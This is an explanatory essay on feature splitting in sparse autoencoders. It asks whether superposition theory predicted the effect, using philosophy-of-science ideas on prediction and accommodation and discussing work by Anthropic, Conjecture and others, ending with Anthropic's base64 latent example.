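# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: was it predicted, and what does it show?

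## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and what counts as a prediction

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into a list of recurring parts. When they allow a longer list, several narrower parts tend to replace a broad one. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named this effect feature splitting in October 2023. Had the theory of superposition, on which the method is based, predicted it?

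Whether feature splitting was predicted depends on what the theory of superposition claims, how sparse autoencoders work, and what "predicted" ought to mean. Philosophers of science have argued about the meaning of prediction since the nineteenth century, and their distinctions fit this case fairly well.

### Features as directions

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. Most of these numbers, or neurons, don't track a single recognisable thing. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the term feature splitting, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small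 language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The theory of superposition proposes that a network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature, in this theory, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading off one feature picks up traces of others, which is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they stored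 more features than they had dimensions, provided that the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case that shows why sparsity should help. Two features share a single number, with A adding 1 to it and B subtracting 1. Reading a positive number as A, a negative number as B and zero as neither is correct unless both are present, because then they cancel. If each feature appears independently on 5 per cent of inputs, this fails on one input in 400. Using the number only for A and always guessing that B is absent fails on one input in 20. The advantage of sharing disappears when features are common. If each misread feature counts as one error, sharing averages 2p² errors per input, where p is the chance that a feature is present, and dropping B averages p, so the two are equal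 at p = 1/2.

The reading has to be nonlinear, and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, is enough. A linear reading of either feature explains at most half its variance, however rare the features are. Two dimensions can hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, and a ReLU recovers any one of them exactly if the other two are absent. If all three appear at equal strength, they sum to zero and can't be distinguished from no features being present.

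In wider layers, the number of features can far exceed the number of dimensions. According to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a width on the order of k log(d/k) is sufficient for d features of which at most k are active at once, given suitable directions and a strong enough decoding method. The theory doesn't determine how many features a given network actually has, and nobody knows how long a dictionary would have to be to hold them all.

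Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. If two features are at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, then both neurons respond to both features even though the features are still at right angles.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a toy model the experimenter supplies the features and can inspect their directions, but in a real language model both the directions and their number are unknown. A standard method such as principal component analysis returns at most one direction per dimension. Dictionary learning looks for a longer list of directions, chosen so that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders are a comparatively weak method of dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose them deliberately, because they scale to very large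 datasets (8 billion activation vectors in that paper) and because a stronger method might find structure that the network itself cannot use.

The autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes n numbers from it:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

From those numbers it rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1. A latent is one activation fᵢ together with its direction dᵢ. Bricken and colleagues call latents "features", which blurs the difference between a unit of the autoencoder and something the network represents. That difference matters here because researchers are trying to find out whether a latent matches anything the network represents.

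Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, minimised a loss of the same form, but simplified the autoencoder by using the same directions to detect a latent and to rebuild the vector. They also explain that the directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, without changing the reconstruction.

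The researcher picks the dictionary size, n, before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 latents, one for each neuron in the layer, to 131,072. Later dictionaries have reached tens of millions. None of these figures is a count of features. Shi and colleagues note that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in one dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were live.

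A small example shows how dictionary size and the penalty interact. Let x = (3, 4), with b = 0 and λ = 0.1, and start with a dictionary of two latents whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Activations of 3 and 4 rebuild x exactly. The number of active latents, known as L0, is 2. The sum of the activations, L1, is 7, so the loss is 0.7. A third latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as x, can rebuild x exactly on its own with an activation of 5. Using only that latent reduces L0 to 1, L1 to 5 and the loss to 0.5.

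The encoder can make this switch. If the new latent has weights (5/3, 5/4) and an offset of −5, it outputs 5 on (3, 4) and 0 on both (3, 0) and (0, 4). If the latent for (1, 0) has weights (1, −3/4), it outputs 3 on (3, 0) and 0 on (3, 4), and a similar choice of weights makes the latent for (0, 1) output 0 on (3, 4) too. So the longer dictionary does better on this input whether or not the network represents anything in the direction (0.6, 0.8), because the loss contains no term for whether it does.

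L1 and L0 usually fall together, as they did there, but they aren't interchangeable. An L1 penalty rewards smaller activations even when the same latents stay active. In the example, training would settle on an activation of 4.95 for the third latent instead of 5, accepting a slightly wrong reconstruction for a slightly lower penalty. An L0 penalty doesn't shrink activations this way, but a count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to use with training methods that work by small adjustments. Some later designs use approximations to get around this. Others keep a set number of the largest activations and discard the rest.

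Bricken and colleagues ask whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are only "a convenient post-hoc description", and they take no side. The answer affects what we should expect from larger dictionaries. If a network has a definite set of features, splitting should presumably stop once the dictionary is large enough to hold them all. If features are only a way of describing activations, there may be no size at which it stops.

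### Predicting a result and fitting it afterwards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. Accommodation, unlike prediction, means fitting a theory to a result that is already known, often by adding an assumption.

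Imre Lakatos judged whole series of theories instead of single ones. Such a series, which he called a research programme, has a hard core that its supporters keep and a protective belt of further assumptions that they revise when results go against them. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) called a series progressive if each new version rules out more possible observations than the last and some of this extra content is then confirmed. Otherwise it is degenerating. He accepted revision in general, but objected to rewording a theory to dispose of an awkward result so that it ends up ruling out less than before. One of his main examples of success was the return of Halley's comet. Newton's mechanics, applied to part of the comet's path, predicted when and where it would return, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre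 Lakatos*, the rival theories made no prediction as exact.

For superposition, the hard core would be the claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. Assumptions about how the features are arranged, and which of them an autoencoder will pick up, belong to the protective belt. If a supporter defined a feature as whatever a dictionary of a given size returns, splitting could not be evidence for or against the theory.

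Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if it was unknown when the theory appeared. Mercury's orbit shows a problem with this criterion, called temporal novelty. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts over time in a way that Newton's mechanics can't explain without an unseen body pulling on the planet. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it without an extra body. Scientists generally take this as support for Einstein's theory, but under temporal novelty it gives the theory no support. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a collaborator of Lakatos, proposed that a fact is novel if the theorist did not build the theory around it, which is called use-novelty. According to Zahar, Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so the shift was use-novel even though it was already known.

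One can object to that repair too, because how well evidence supports a theory shouldn't depend on what the theorist was thinking. John Worrall, another early defender of use-novelty, came to largely agree. In his mature account, what matters is whether the theorist needed the fact to arrive at the theory, regardless of what actually happened. His *Prediction and accommodation revisited* explicitly denies that it matters whether the fact or the theory came first.

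His stock example is the wave theory of light, whose core does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from it. The completed theory is then guaranteed to fit the fringes, so they support it only if there is independent reason to believe that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that success does support the core. An added assumption about features, such as that they come in families with similar directions, could have the same role as the wavelength. If researchers adopted it because they had observed splitting, then splitting by itself would give superposition very little support, but a further consequence of the assumption, correctly predicted in advance, would give it some.

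Accommodation should probably count against a theory less than Lakatos thought. Deborah Mayo gives a simple counterexample in which someone works out the mean of a class's test scores and then proposes that the mean is that number. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it as strongly as data can, because they would not have fitted it had it been false. John Maynard Keynes thought the special merit of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a theory proposed before the evidence comes in usually has other reasons behind it, and that those reasons make it credible.

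The objections still allow a more modest claim, that the history of a theory can be a clue to its quality. Someone fitting a theory to a known result may add an assumption that fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Defenders of phlogiston did this when they gave it negative weight to explain why some substances get heavier when they burn. A correct forecast is good evidence that nobody added such an assumption to fit the result.

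A correct forecast is impressive to the extent that the result was hard to guess. In Patrick Maher's example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites them, and guesses the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The forecaster's hundredth call seems far more trustworthy, because a reliable method is much easier to believe in than 99 lucky guesses. But when Marc Lange changed the sequence to strictly alternating tails and heads, the difference between the two people mostly disappeared, because anyone can see how the pattern continues.

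### Rival theories and the four tests

The rival theories matter as much as the dates of the predictions. In Alan Musgrave's 1974 account of novelty, a consequence of a theory counts as a novel prediction if the best competing theory does not also imply it. Mayo's notion of a severe test is similar, since a test is severe when a theory would probably fail it if the theory were false. A result multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under them. If feature splitting has a probability of 0.9 under both superposition and a rival, observing it leaves the odds unchanged, even if a supporter of superposition wrote down the forecast years ahead. If its probability under the rival is 0.3, the odds in favor of superposition triple.

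A similar problem has already come up in interpretability research. Researchers often score a dictionary by checking how well a short description in words predicts when each latent fires. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept autoencoders' directions close to their random starting values during training, and that these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations. A good score is therefore poor evidence that training has found the network's features.

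The same worry applies to feature splitting. A clustering program set to find ten groups instead of five will normally return finer groups whatever the data, even when no superposition is involved. Feature splitting is therefore weak evidence for superposition unless the effect is more specific than this, or superposition implies something more specific about it.

Four questions follow from all this.

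1. Did anyone state the result beforehand? The cut-off is 4 October 2023, the publication date of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Six of its authors had also signed *Toy Models of Superposition* a year earlier, so some of them may well have expected splitting privately, but only a dated text can settle it.
2. Does the result follow from the theory, and with which added assumptions? The overlap of directions is one claim, and how features are arranged or how an autoencoder divides them up are others.
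3. Did the theorists use the result in building the theory? For the core, published in 2022, the answer is almost certainly no. Every assumption that somebody added after October 2023 needs its own answer.
4. Would rival theories lead one to expect the result too? This includes rivals that appeared later, since the date of a competing explanation has no bearing on whether it is right.

The questions don't carry equal weight. Mercury's orbit fails the question about dates but, if Zahar had his history right, passes the rest, and it remains standard evidence for general relativity. A forecast that also follows from every rival theory can pass the question about dates and still provide almost no evidence for any one of them.

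## What superposition theory implied about dictionary size before October 2023

Two texts from before October 2023 are relevant to how a dictionary's contents should depend on its size. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, contains experiments on how small networks without room for every feature store those that tend to occur together. Three months later, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture worked out what a dictionary with too few or too many latents should contain. Neither text mentions feature splitting, but a reader could have predicted part of it from either.

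### Features that occur together

Most experiments in *Toy Models* use independent features. Because features in real networks are often correlated, the paper also tests features that come in groups. In a correlated group, all the features are present or absent together, much as fur, ears and eyes are in pictures of animals. In an anticorrelated group, at most one feature is present at a time. Most of the networks trained on these groups had to store four or six features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues could plot every feature's direction.

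With two correlated pairs of features, training placed the two members of each pair at right angles. Members of different pairs then had to overlap, which does less harm because they rarely occur together. With three pairs, there was no room for right angles, so training placed the members of each pair side by side. It placed anticorrelated features in opposite directions.

Opposite directions work well for features that never occur together, as in the earlier example of two features sharing a single number, but features that always occur together would cancel each other out. If those features have similar directions instead, each inflates the reading of the other, but the other is at least present.

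When there isn't enough room even for that, the network collapses the pair into a single direction. It stores the pair's principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between a and b.

Merging the two features produces a smaller error than dropping one. Suppose a and b are always active together, with independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network has room for only one number. If it stores the sum, its best estimate of each feature is (a + b)/2, and the squared errors add up to (a − b)²/2. Each value has a variance of 1/12, so (a − b)² averages 1/6 and the total squared error averages 1/12. If the network stores a alone and returns 0 for b, the squared error averages 1/3, the mean of b², which is four times as large.

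Both figures are for inputs on which the pair is active. If the pair is active on a fraction p of inputs, merging adds an average loss of p/12. Dropping b adds p/3, or p/3 − p²/4 if the network returns the best constant for b instead of 0. Even with the best constant, dropping b adds nearly four times as much loss as merging when the features are rare. At p = 1 both losses are 1/12 and merging has no advantage, because a and b are correlated only in whether they are active, and their values when active are independent.

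Elhage and colleagues observed the collapse happening in stages in a network with two dimensions and six features in three correlated pairs. They varied only the features' density, the chance that a feature is present.

| Density | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair collapsed |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs collapsed |
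| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs collapsed |
| above about 0.5 | equivalent to principal component analysis |

As the features become more common, interference grows, and having fewer directions becomes worth the loss of detail.

Features can merge even when they aren't correlated. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two independent features in one dimension. When both features are important and fairly common, the best solution gives them nearly the same direction. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this was possible.

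A network with too few dimensions for its features can also drop one. In another of the experiments, five independent features, each present on 5 per cent of inputs, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature was made roughly 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. This is an important alternative to splitting in dictionaries. If a small dictionary omits a feature and a larger one includes it, the larger one has gained a latent without any broad latent splitting.

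### An earlier use of the word "split"

*Toy Models* uses the word "split" in a passage about training. Elhage and colleagues tracked how a model learned two correlated groups of three features in three dimensions. They found that learning went through distinct stages, starting from a solution like that of principal component analysis, and compared this with earlier work on hierarchical features, in which networks "split" their embedding vectors in much the same way.

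The earlier work, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity such as a ReLU. When the training data have a hierarchical structure, the network's representations separate broad categories before finer ones. For example, they would separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. Shallow networks do not go through this progressive differentiation.

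This splitting happens during training, in a network whose size stays the same, so it is not a prediction about dictionaries. It may count slightly against superposition as the explanation of feature splitting. Representations in deep linear networks split even though, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a linear network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions. Hierarchical data and a learning process that picks up the largest differences first seem to be enough to produce the splitting.

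### From a network to a dictionary

The collapse result is about the directions in which a network stores its own features. Researchers train a dictionary afterwards on the network's activations. If the network has merged a and b into one direction, the activations no longer contain the difference between them, so a dictionary of any size will fail to separate them. Applied directly, the collapse result limits how far latents can split.

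Deriving feature splitting from superposition theory requires assuming that an autoencoder with too few latents treats correlated features as a network with too few dimensions does. Suppose that the network stores feature a along (1, 0) and feature b along (0, 1), and that the dictionary has only one latent for both. The best direction for that latent is (1, 1)/√2. With an activation of (a + b)/√2, it reconstructs each coordinate as (a + b)/2, and the error is 1/12 as before. A dictionary with a second latent can reduce the error to zero through feature splitting, replacing the broad latent with two narrower ones along (1, 0) and (0, 1).

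The arithmetic is the same as for the network, but the example does not involve superposition. The two directions are at right angles, and only the dictionary has too little capacity. The example would work equally well in a network that stored no more features than it had dimensions.

It also leaves out the sparsity penalty. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), the penalty made a composite latent worthwhile even though the dictionary already had a separate latent for each part. A larger dictionary therefore separates merged features only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added penalty for having more latents active.

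*Toy Models* gives little guidance on how many latents would be enough. Elhage and colleagues favour defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They say that cat and car are features, whereas cat + car seems to be a mixture of features. By that standard, the merged latent in the example is a mistake, not a coarser feature.

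A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* also mentions often imagining infinitely many features, with importance falling towards zero. If so, no dictionary would ever be complete, and every larger one would find new features. But these would be rarer features that smaller dictionaries had left out, so finding them doesn't imply that the existing latents will split.

Compressed sensing sets an upper bound on the number of features that can be stored in a given number of dimensions. If each of n features is present with probability p, storing them recoverably takes at least on the order of n × p × log(1/p) dimensions. Up to an unspecified constant factor, 512 dimensions can therefore hold about 74,000 features if each is present on one input in a thousand, or about 37 million if each is present on one in a million. Elhage and colleagues thought that language models have even rarer features,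 such as those for particular people with a modest public presence. The bound is therefore too high to help much in choosing a dictionary size.

"Toy Models of Superposition" warns that researchers extracting features from a trained network would no longer find it easy to know how many to look for, and that the list of features might have to be a thousand or more times longer than the list of neurons. Its open questions include how many features to expect, but not what a list of the wrong length would contain.

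### Conjecture's way of counting features

That question came up in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022. They started with artificial activations made from features they had chosen, so that they could check the answer. The features were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

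They then trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty and compared the latents with the features. To their "slight surprise", the latents' directions closely matched the features' directions. They had thought an autoencoder might rebuild the activations well without finding the features behind them, which did happen when the penalty was too weak.

Their measure of success was mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each direction gᵢ in one list, one finds the most similar direction dⱼ in the other list, and then averages these best matches:

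MMCS = average over i of [ maximum over j of cos(gᵢ, dⱼ) ]

The first list contains the features themselves when they are known, or the latents of the smaller dictionary when researchers compare two dictionaries. In the example above, the merged latent (1, 1)/√2 has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the two latents that replace it. A latent that equally merges k features at right angles to each other has a similarity of 1/√k with each, or 0.5 for four features.

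Conjecture found that dictionaries with one to eight times as many entries as there were true features recovered those features almost completely. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) declined only slowly as the dictionary grew, so making the dictionary too large seemed to do little harm.

To estimate the true number for a real network, the researchers proposed comparing dictionaries of different sizes with each other. Their reasoning was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but has "only one way to be right". They considered four cases:

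- If both dictionaries have the true size, both contain the true features and MMCS is as high as it can be.
- If one dictionary is too small, its latents are combinations of features, probably correlated ones, or else it contains only the most common features. MMCS is lower.
- If one dictionary is too large and the other has the true size, both contain all the features. The surplus latents are dead, meaning that they never activate, or they duplicate others. MMCS ignores them and stays at its maximum.
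- If both dictionaries are too large, MMCS also compares the smaller one's surplus latents with the larger one's. These have no reason to match, so MMCS is somewhat lower.

MMCS should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has exactly the true number of latents.

This put two claims about dictionary size on record ten months before Anthropic's paper. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are true features merges correlated features, while one with more still returns the same features, and its extra latents are idle or redundant. Together, these claims imply that enlarging a small dictionary should replace merged latents with separate ones until every feature has its own, and that this should then stop. The Conjecture researchers didn't state this implication, though it is a small step from what they wrote, because they wanted a way to find the right size and didn't need to describe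 how one dictionary's latents turn into another's.

Trenton Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, is thanked in the report for his comments. He had therefore probably seen the argument before he and his coauthors named feature splitting, which makes it harder to treat their 2023 finding as a complete surprise.

The experiments supported the claim about merging less well than the text suggests. A dictionary that is too small can also leave features out, a possibility mentioned briefly in the list of cases, and this has the opposite effect on MMCS from merging. In the two-feature example, a single latent along (1, 0) has a perfect match in the larger dictionary and scores 1. In June 2023, a commentator on the report noticed that the highest similarity in the toy results appeared to lie at half the true number of features. This would be expected if the small dictionaries had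 kept the most common features whole and ignored the others. Feature frequencies in the toy data fell off exponentially, so ignoring the rarest features would have increased the loss very little. Later researchers did find small dictionaries mixing correlated features, and named the effect feature hedging.

The claim about stability had better but still limited support. MMCS against the true features uses only the best match for each feature, so the surplus latents could be composites, near-copies or noise without affecting the score. According to the report, MMCS does not detect redundant copies. The L1 penalty does not eliminate exact duplicates either, since one latent with an activation of 5 incurs the same penalty as two identical latents with activations of 2.5.

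The toy features also had random directions, so the data contained nothing like a family of related features. If splitting depends on such families, this experiment was unlikely to show it, no matter how large the dictionaries were.

### The language model that didn't fit

The researchers next applied the method to a small language model with 31 million parameters, six layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained dictionaries of many sizes on activations from inside its second layer and looked for the signs that had indicated the correct size in the toy data.

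One of these signs was dead latents. Dictionaries trained on the toy data had almost none until they had more latents than there were true features or the penalty became too strong. Even the largest dictionaries trained on the language model had none. Taken at face value, this meant that the model had more than 100,000 features, or roughly 390 for each of its 256 dimensions. Conjecture advised readers to treat the result with great caution. Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all, because people had made too much of it.

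The comparison between dictionaries was no clearer. MMCS remained low, so dictionaries of different sizes had often learned quite different latents. A faint band of higher similarity appeared, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it ended within the range of sizes they tried.

These results are consistent with the argument about dictionary size. If the true number of features was far above 100,000, every dictionary was too small, and the argument predicts both low similarity and no dead latents. But a model with no definite list of features could produce the same results. The method works only if there is a true number to find, and the data gave no independent evidence of one.

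The report lists several possible explanations. The dictionaries may have been too small or trained too briefly. The activations may have contained noise that the toy data lacked. They are also mostly positive at that point in a network, while the toy features pointed in all directions. The toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions, and may have had the wrong pattern of correlations and frequencies.

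A further suggestion, which concerns the theory itself, is that real language model data may have no consistent true features, and that a feature might be "better represented by a distribution over directions" than by a single direction. Of the work discussed here that was published before October 2023, this comes closest to anticipating that features could keep splitting indefinitely.

Suppose a feature's direction varies between inputs within a 60-degree fan. A single latent in the middle of the fan is off by up to 30 degrees, which leaves a squared error of up to 0.25 for an activation vector of length 1. Two latents, each in the middle of half the fan, reduce the maximum error to 0.067, and four reduce it to 0.017. Each increase in dictionary size improves the reconstruction, even though the network has only one feature there.

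The researchers didn't draw that conclusion. They mentioned the idea as one reason the real data might look different from the toy data, and suggested imitating it by adding small random shifts to the toy features' directions. The idea is hard to reconcile with the method they had just proposed, because if features are spread over many directions, no dictionary size is exactly right.

### Follow-ups in 2023

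Sharkey, Braun and Millidge came to favour the explanation that the earlier mismatch between the toy data and the language model arose because their autoencoders were severely undertrained. In *Minor sparse coding update*, slides posted in April 2023, they repeated the comparison with eight times as many toy features as dimensions. They also used a much smaller language model, with 16 dimensions in its main stream and 64 in the layer where they applied the dictionary. The toy data and the language model now gave similar pictures, and they very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. Undertraining may well explain the earlier mismatch, but they had also changed the language model, so the new result doesn't isolate the cause.

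The slides describe a random sample of 31 latents. Many are narrow. One responds to commas after numbers, another to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to the 9 in dates such as 19xx. Two respond to the word "score". One responds to "score" and "upvotes", meaning points won on a website, and the other to scientific or musical scores. A third responds to scores of zero and also to the word "my".

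So a dictionary with separate latents for different uses of one word existed months before Anthropic's paper. Sharkey and colleagues didn't trace these latents back to a smaller dictionary, though, so we can't tell whether a broader "score" latent came before them, as it would in feature splitting. They marked six of the 31 latents as polysemantic or possibly so. One of the six responded to abbreviations for equations and also to parts of words for brain anatomy. If this was a case of merging, it wasn't the merging of correlated features that the theory describes, because the two have no obvious reason to occur together.

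In June 2023 two researchers outside Conjecture replicated its work on their own six-layer language model, applying the dictionaries where it had 128 dimensions. They found that MMCS rose quickly with dictionary size and then levelled off, although the match between their largest dictionaries looked weaker. They also explained why larger dictionaries had seemed to need larger penalties in the original report. Conjecture had divided the penalty by the number of latents, and the effect disappeared when the replicators stopped doing this.

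They learned the most by looking at individual similarities as well as the average. The similarities fell into two groups. Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 2,048, most had no counterpart in the dictionary of 4,096, and their best matches had similarities of around 0.25 to 0.4, as expected from random directions. Many of these unmatched latents never activated. Even so, the dictionary of 2,048 contained more well-matched latents than the dictionary of 512.

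If splitting had been common at these sizes, many similarities should have fallen between chance and 1. A latent that merges two features at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each successor, and the similarity should be higher if the successors resemble one another. Instead, the similarities clustered near 1 and at the level of chance, which looks more like a stable core of features surrounded by latents that hadn't learned a feature. So the best evidence available in the summer of 2023 favoured stability, at least for a very small model. However, the similarities kept rising with further training, so slowly that the replicators couldn't say whether the dictionaries would ever fully agree.

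### Units that become finer in larger models

The one report of something similar in networks themselves came in May 2023, when Gurnee and colleagues reported that some features in small language models split into finer-grained ones in larger models. *Toy Models* applies to this result without any added assumption about dictionaries, because a larger network has more dimensions and can keep apart features that a smaller one had to merge. But the larger network may also have learned distinctions that the smaller one never made, and superposition isn't needed to explain that.

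Neither explanation applies to a dictionary, because enlarging a dictionary doesn't change the language model or its activations. Any finer distinction that appears either was already in the activations or was introduced by the autoencoder when it divided something that the network represents as one. A finding about larger networks can't show which of these happened.

Elhage and colleagues trace superposition in neural networks back to earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several senses may be a sum of vectors for the separate senses. This gives a reason to expect that decomposition will find finer units than words, but not that those units will change with the size of the dictionary.

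Researchers in this field had occasionally made dated forecasts. The current version of *Toy Models* includes an account by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers had found that they couldn't read the board state linearly from the network's activations, which counted against the idea that features are directions. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, argued that the features might still be directions if the network was using a different set of them. Nanda then found that the network represents each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, and that the board state can be read linearly in those terms. The theory could have failed this test, and its supporters had committed themselves beforehand. None of the texts from before October 2023 described here contains a comparable prediction about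 splitting.

### Which features should split?

The argument about merging has a further gap, because it depends on features occurring together. Many of the distinctions we would expect a larger dictionary to draw are between things that exclude each other. For example, *Toy Models* suggests that early layers may need a separate feature for the word "die" in each of English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, because its meaning differs between them. Any one occurrence is normally in only one of these languages.

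The calculation gives a different result for such features. Suppose that a and b are equally common but never occur together, and that their directions are at right angles. If a single latent lies midway between them, the squared error when a is active is a²/2, which averages 1/6, and likewise for b. If the latent represents only a, the error is zero when a is active and averages 1/3 when b is, so the overall average is also 1/6. Merging therefore doesn't reduce the error, and the sparsity penalty favours leaving b out because the merged latent has a higher average activation. A small dictionary should therefore omit one of the two features, and a larger one should simply add it.

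Merging two features into one latent reduces error if their directions are already similar. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, a latent midway between the two directions leaves an average error of 0.033, while a latent along one of them leaves 0.06. But in the *Toy Models* experiments, training placed mutually exclusive features in opposite directions rather than similar ones.

One solution is to suppose that the network also has a general feature, present whenever any of the specific ones is. The activation for each specific case is then the sum of the general direction and the specific one. If all these directions are at right angles and equally strong, any two cases have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A small dictionary could then cover the whole family with one latent, and a larger dictionary could give each member its own. The correlated and anticorrelated groups in *Toy Models* contain no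 such general feature, and Conjecture drew its toy features' directions at random, so anyone using either text to predict that such families split would have had to add this assumption.

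## Anthropic's one-layer model: one base64 latent becomes three

Six of the researchers who named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) had raised it as a concern five months earlier. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, they asked how anyone could choose a dictionary large enough to contain every feature "without splitting a true feature into many parts". In May they treated splitting as a fault of dictionaries that are too large, but by October they saw it as a sign that a larger dictionary was showing more of what was there.

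The May notes also proposed finding the right dictionary size by adding up the information needed to record both the dictionary and the activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to record, but it can make the activations sparser, so they take less. On artificial data made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, the curve of error against total information "bounced" when the dictionary had exactly the true number of features. The team thought a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there were real features to find. By October, Bricken and colleagues had measured total information on a language model and found that it generally didn't track how interpretable the latents were. They published their comparison of dictionary sizes without a test for the right size.

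### The network and its dictionaries

The language model had one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They expected a model this small to have fewer features than a large one, so a modest dictionary might cover them all. The path from the neurons to the model's prediction of the next token is also almost linear, which let them calculate each latent's effect on the prediction directly. These effects are the latent's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. A high weight means the latent makes that token more likely to come next.

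The main series of dictionaries runs from A/0, with 512 latents, to A/5, with 131,072. A/1 has 4,096 latents and A/2 has 16,384. The sparsity penalty had the same weight throughout the series, so differences between the dictionaries should mostly reflect their size. Each latent is labeled with its dictionary's name followed by its own number, as in A/1/2357.

### Letters, digits and hidden text

Base64 encodes arbitrary data using 64 characters: the upper-case and lower-case letters, the ten digits, + and /. Long random-looking strings in web addresses are often base64. In the smallest dictionary, one latent, A/0/45, seems to be active on every token of base64 strings, and it makes similar random-looking tokens more likely to follow. In A/1, three latents together cover the same tokens, and in A/2 there are many more.

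Two of the three were fairly easy to interpret. A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. Their logit weights favour almost the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower weights to digits. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the current token is a lone "8", the next one therefore can't be a digit. The network can use this to improve its prediction even in a random string.

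The third latent, A/1/1544, fired on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule. A co-author who posts as thebasepoint (2023) wrote that Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAg", which is how base64 writes three spaces. In ASCII, the standard numbering of basic text characters, a space is 00100000 in binary. Three spaces make 24 binary digits, which base64 splits into groups of six: 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g.

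Chen then decoded all the examples on which the latent had fired from base64, and every one came out as readable text, usually computer code. The team also checked the examples that most strongly activated the other two latents, and none contained stretches that decoded to ASCII. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so a random group of four base64 characters has about a 5 per cent chance of decoding to three of them. The chance that sixteen characters in a row decode entirely to printable ASCII is less than one in 100,000.

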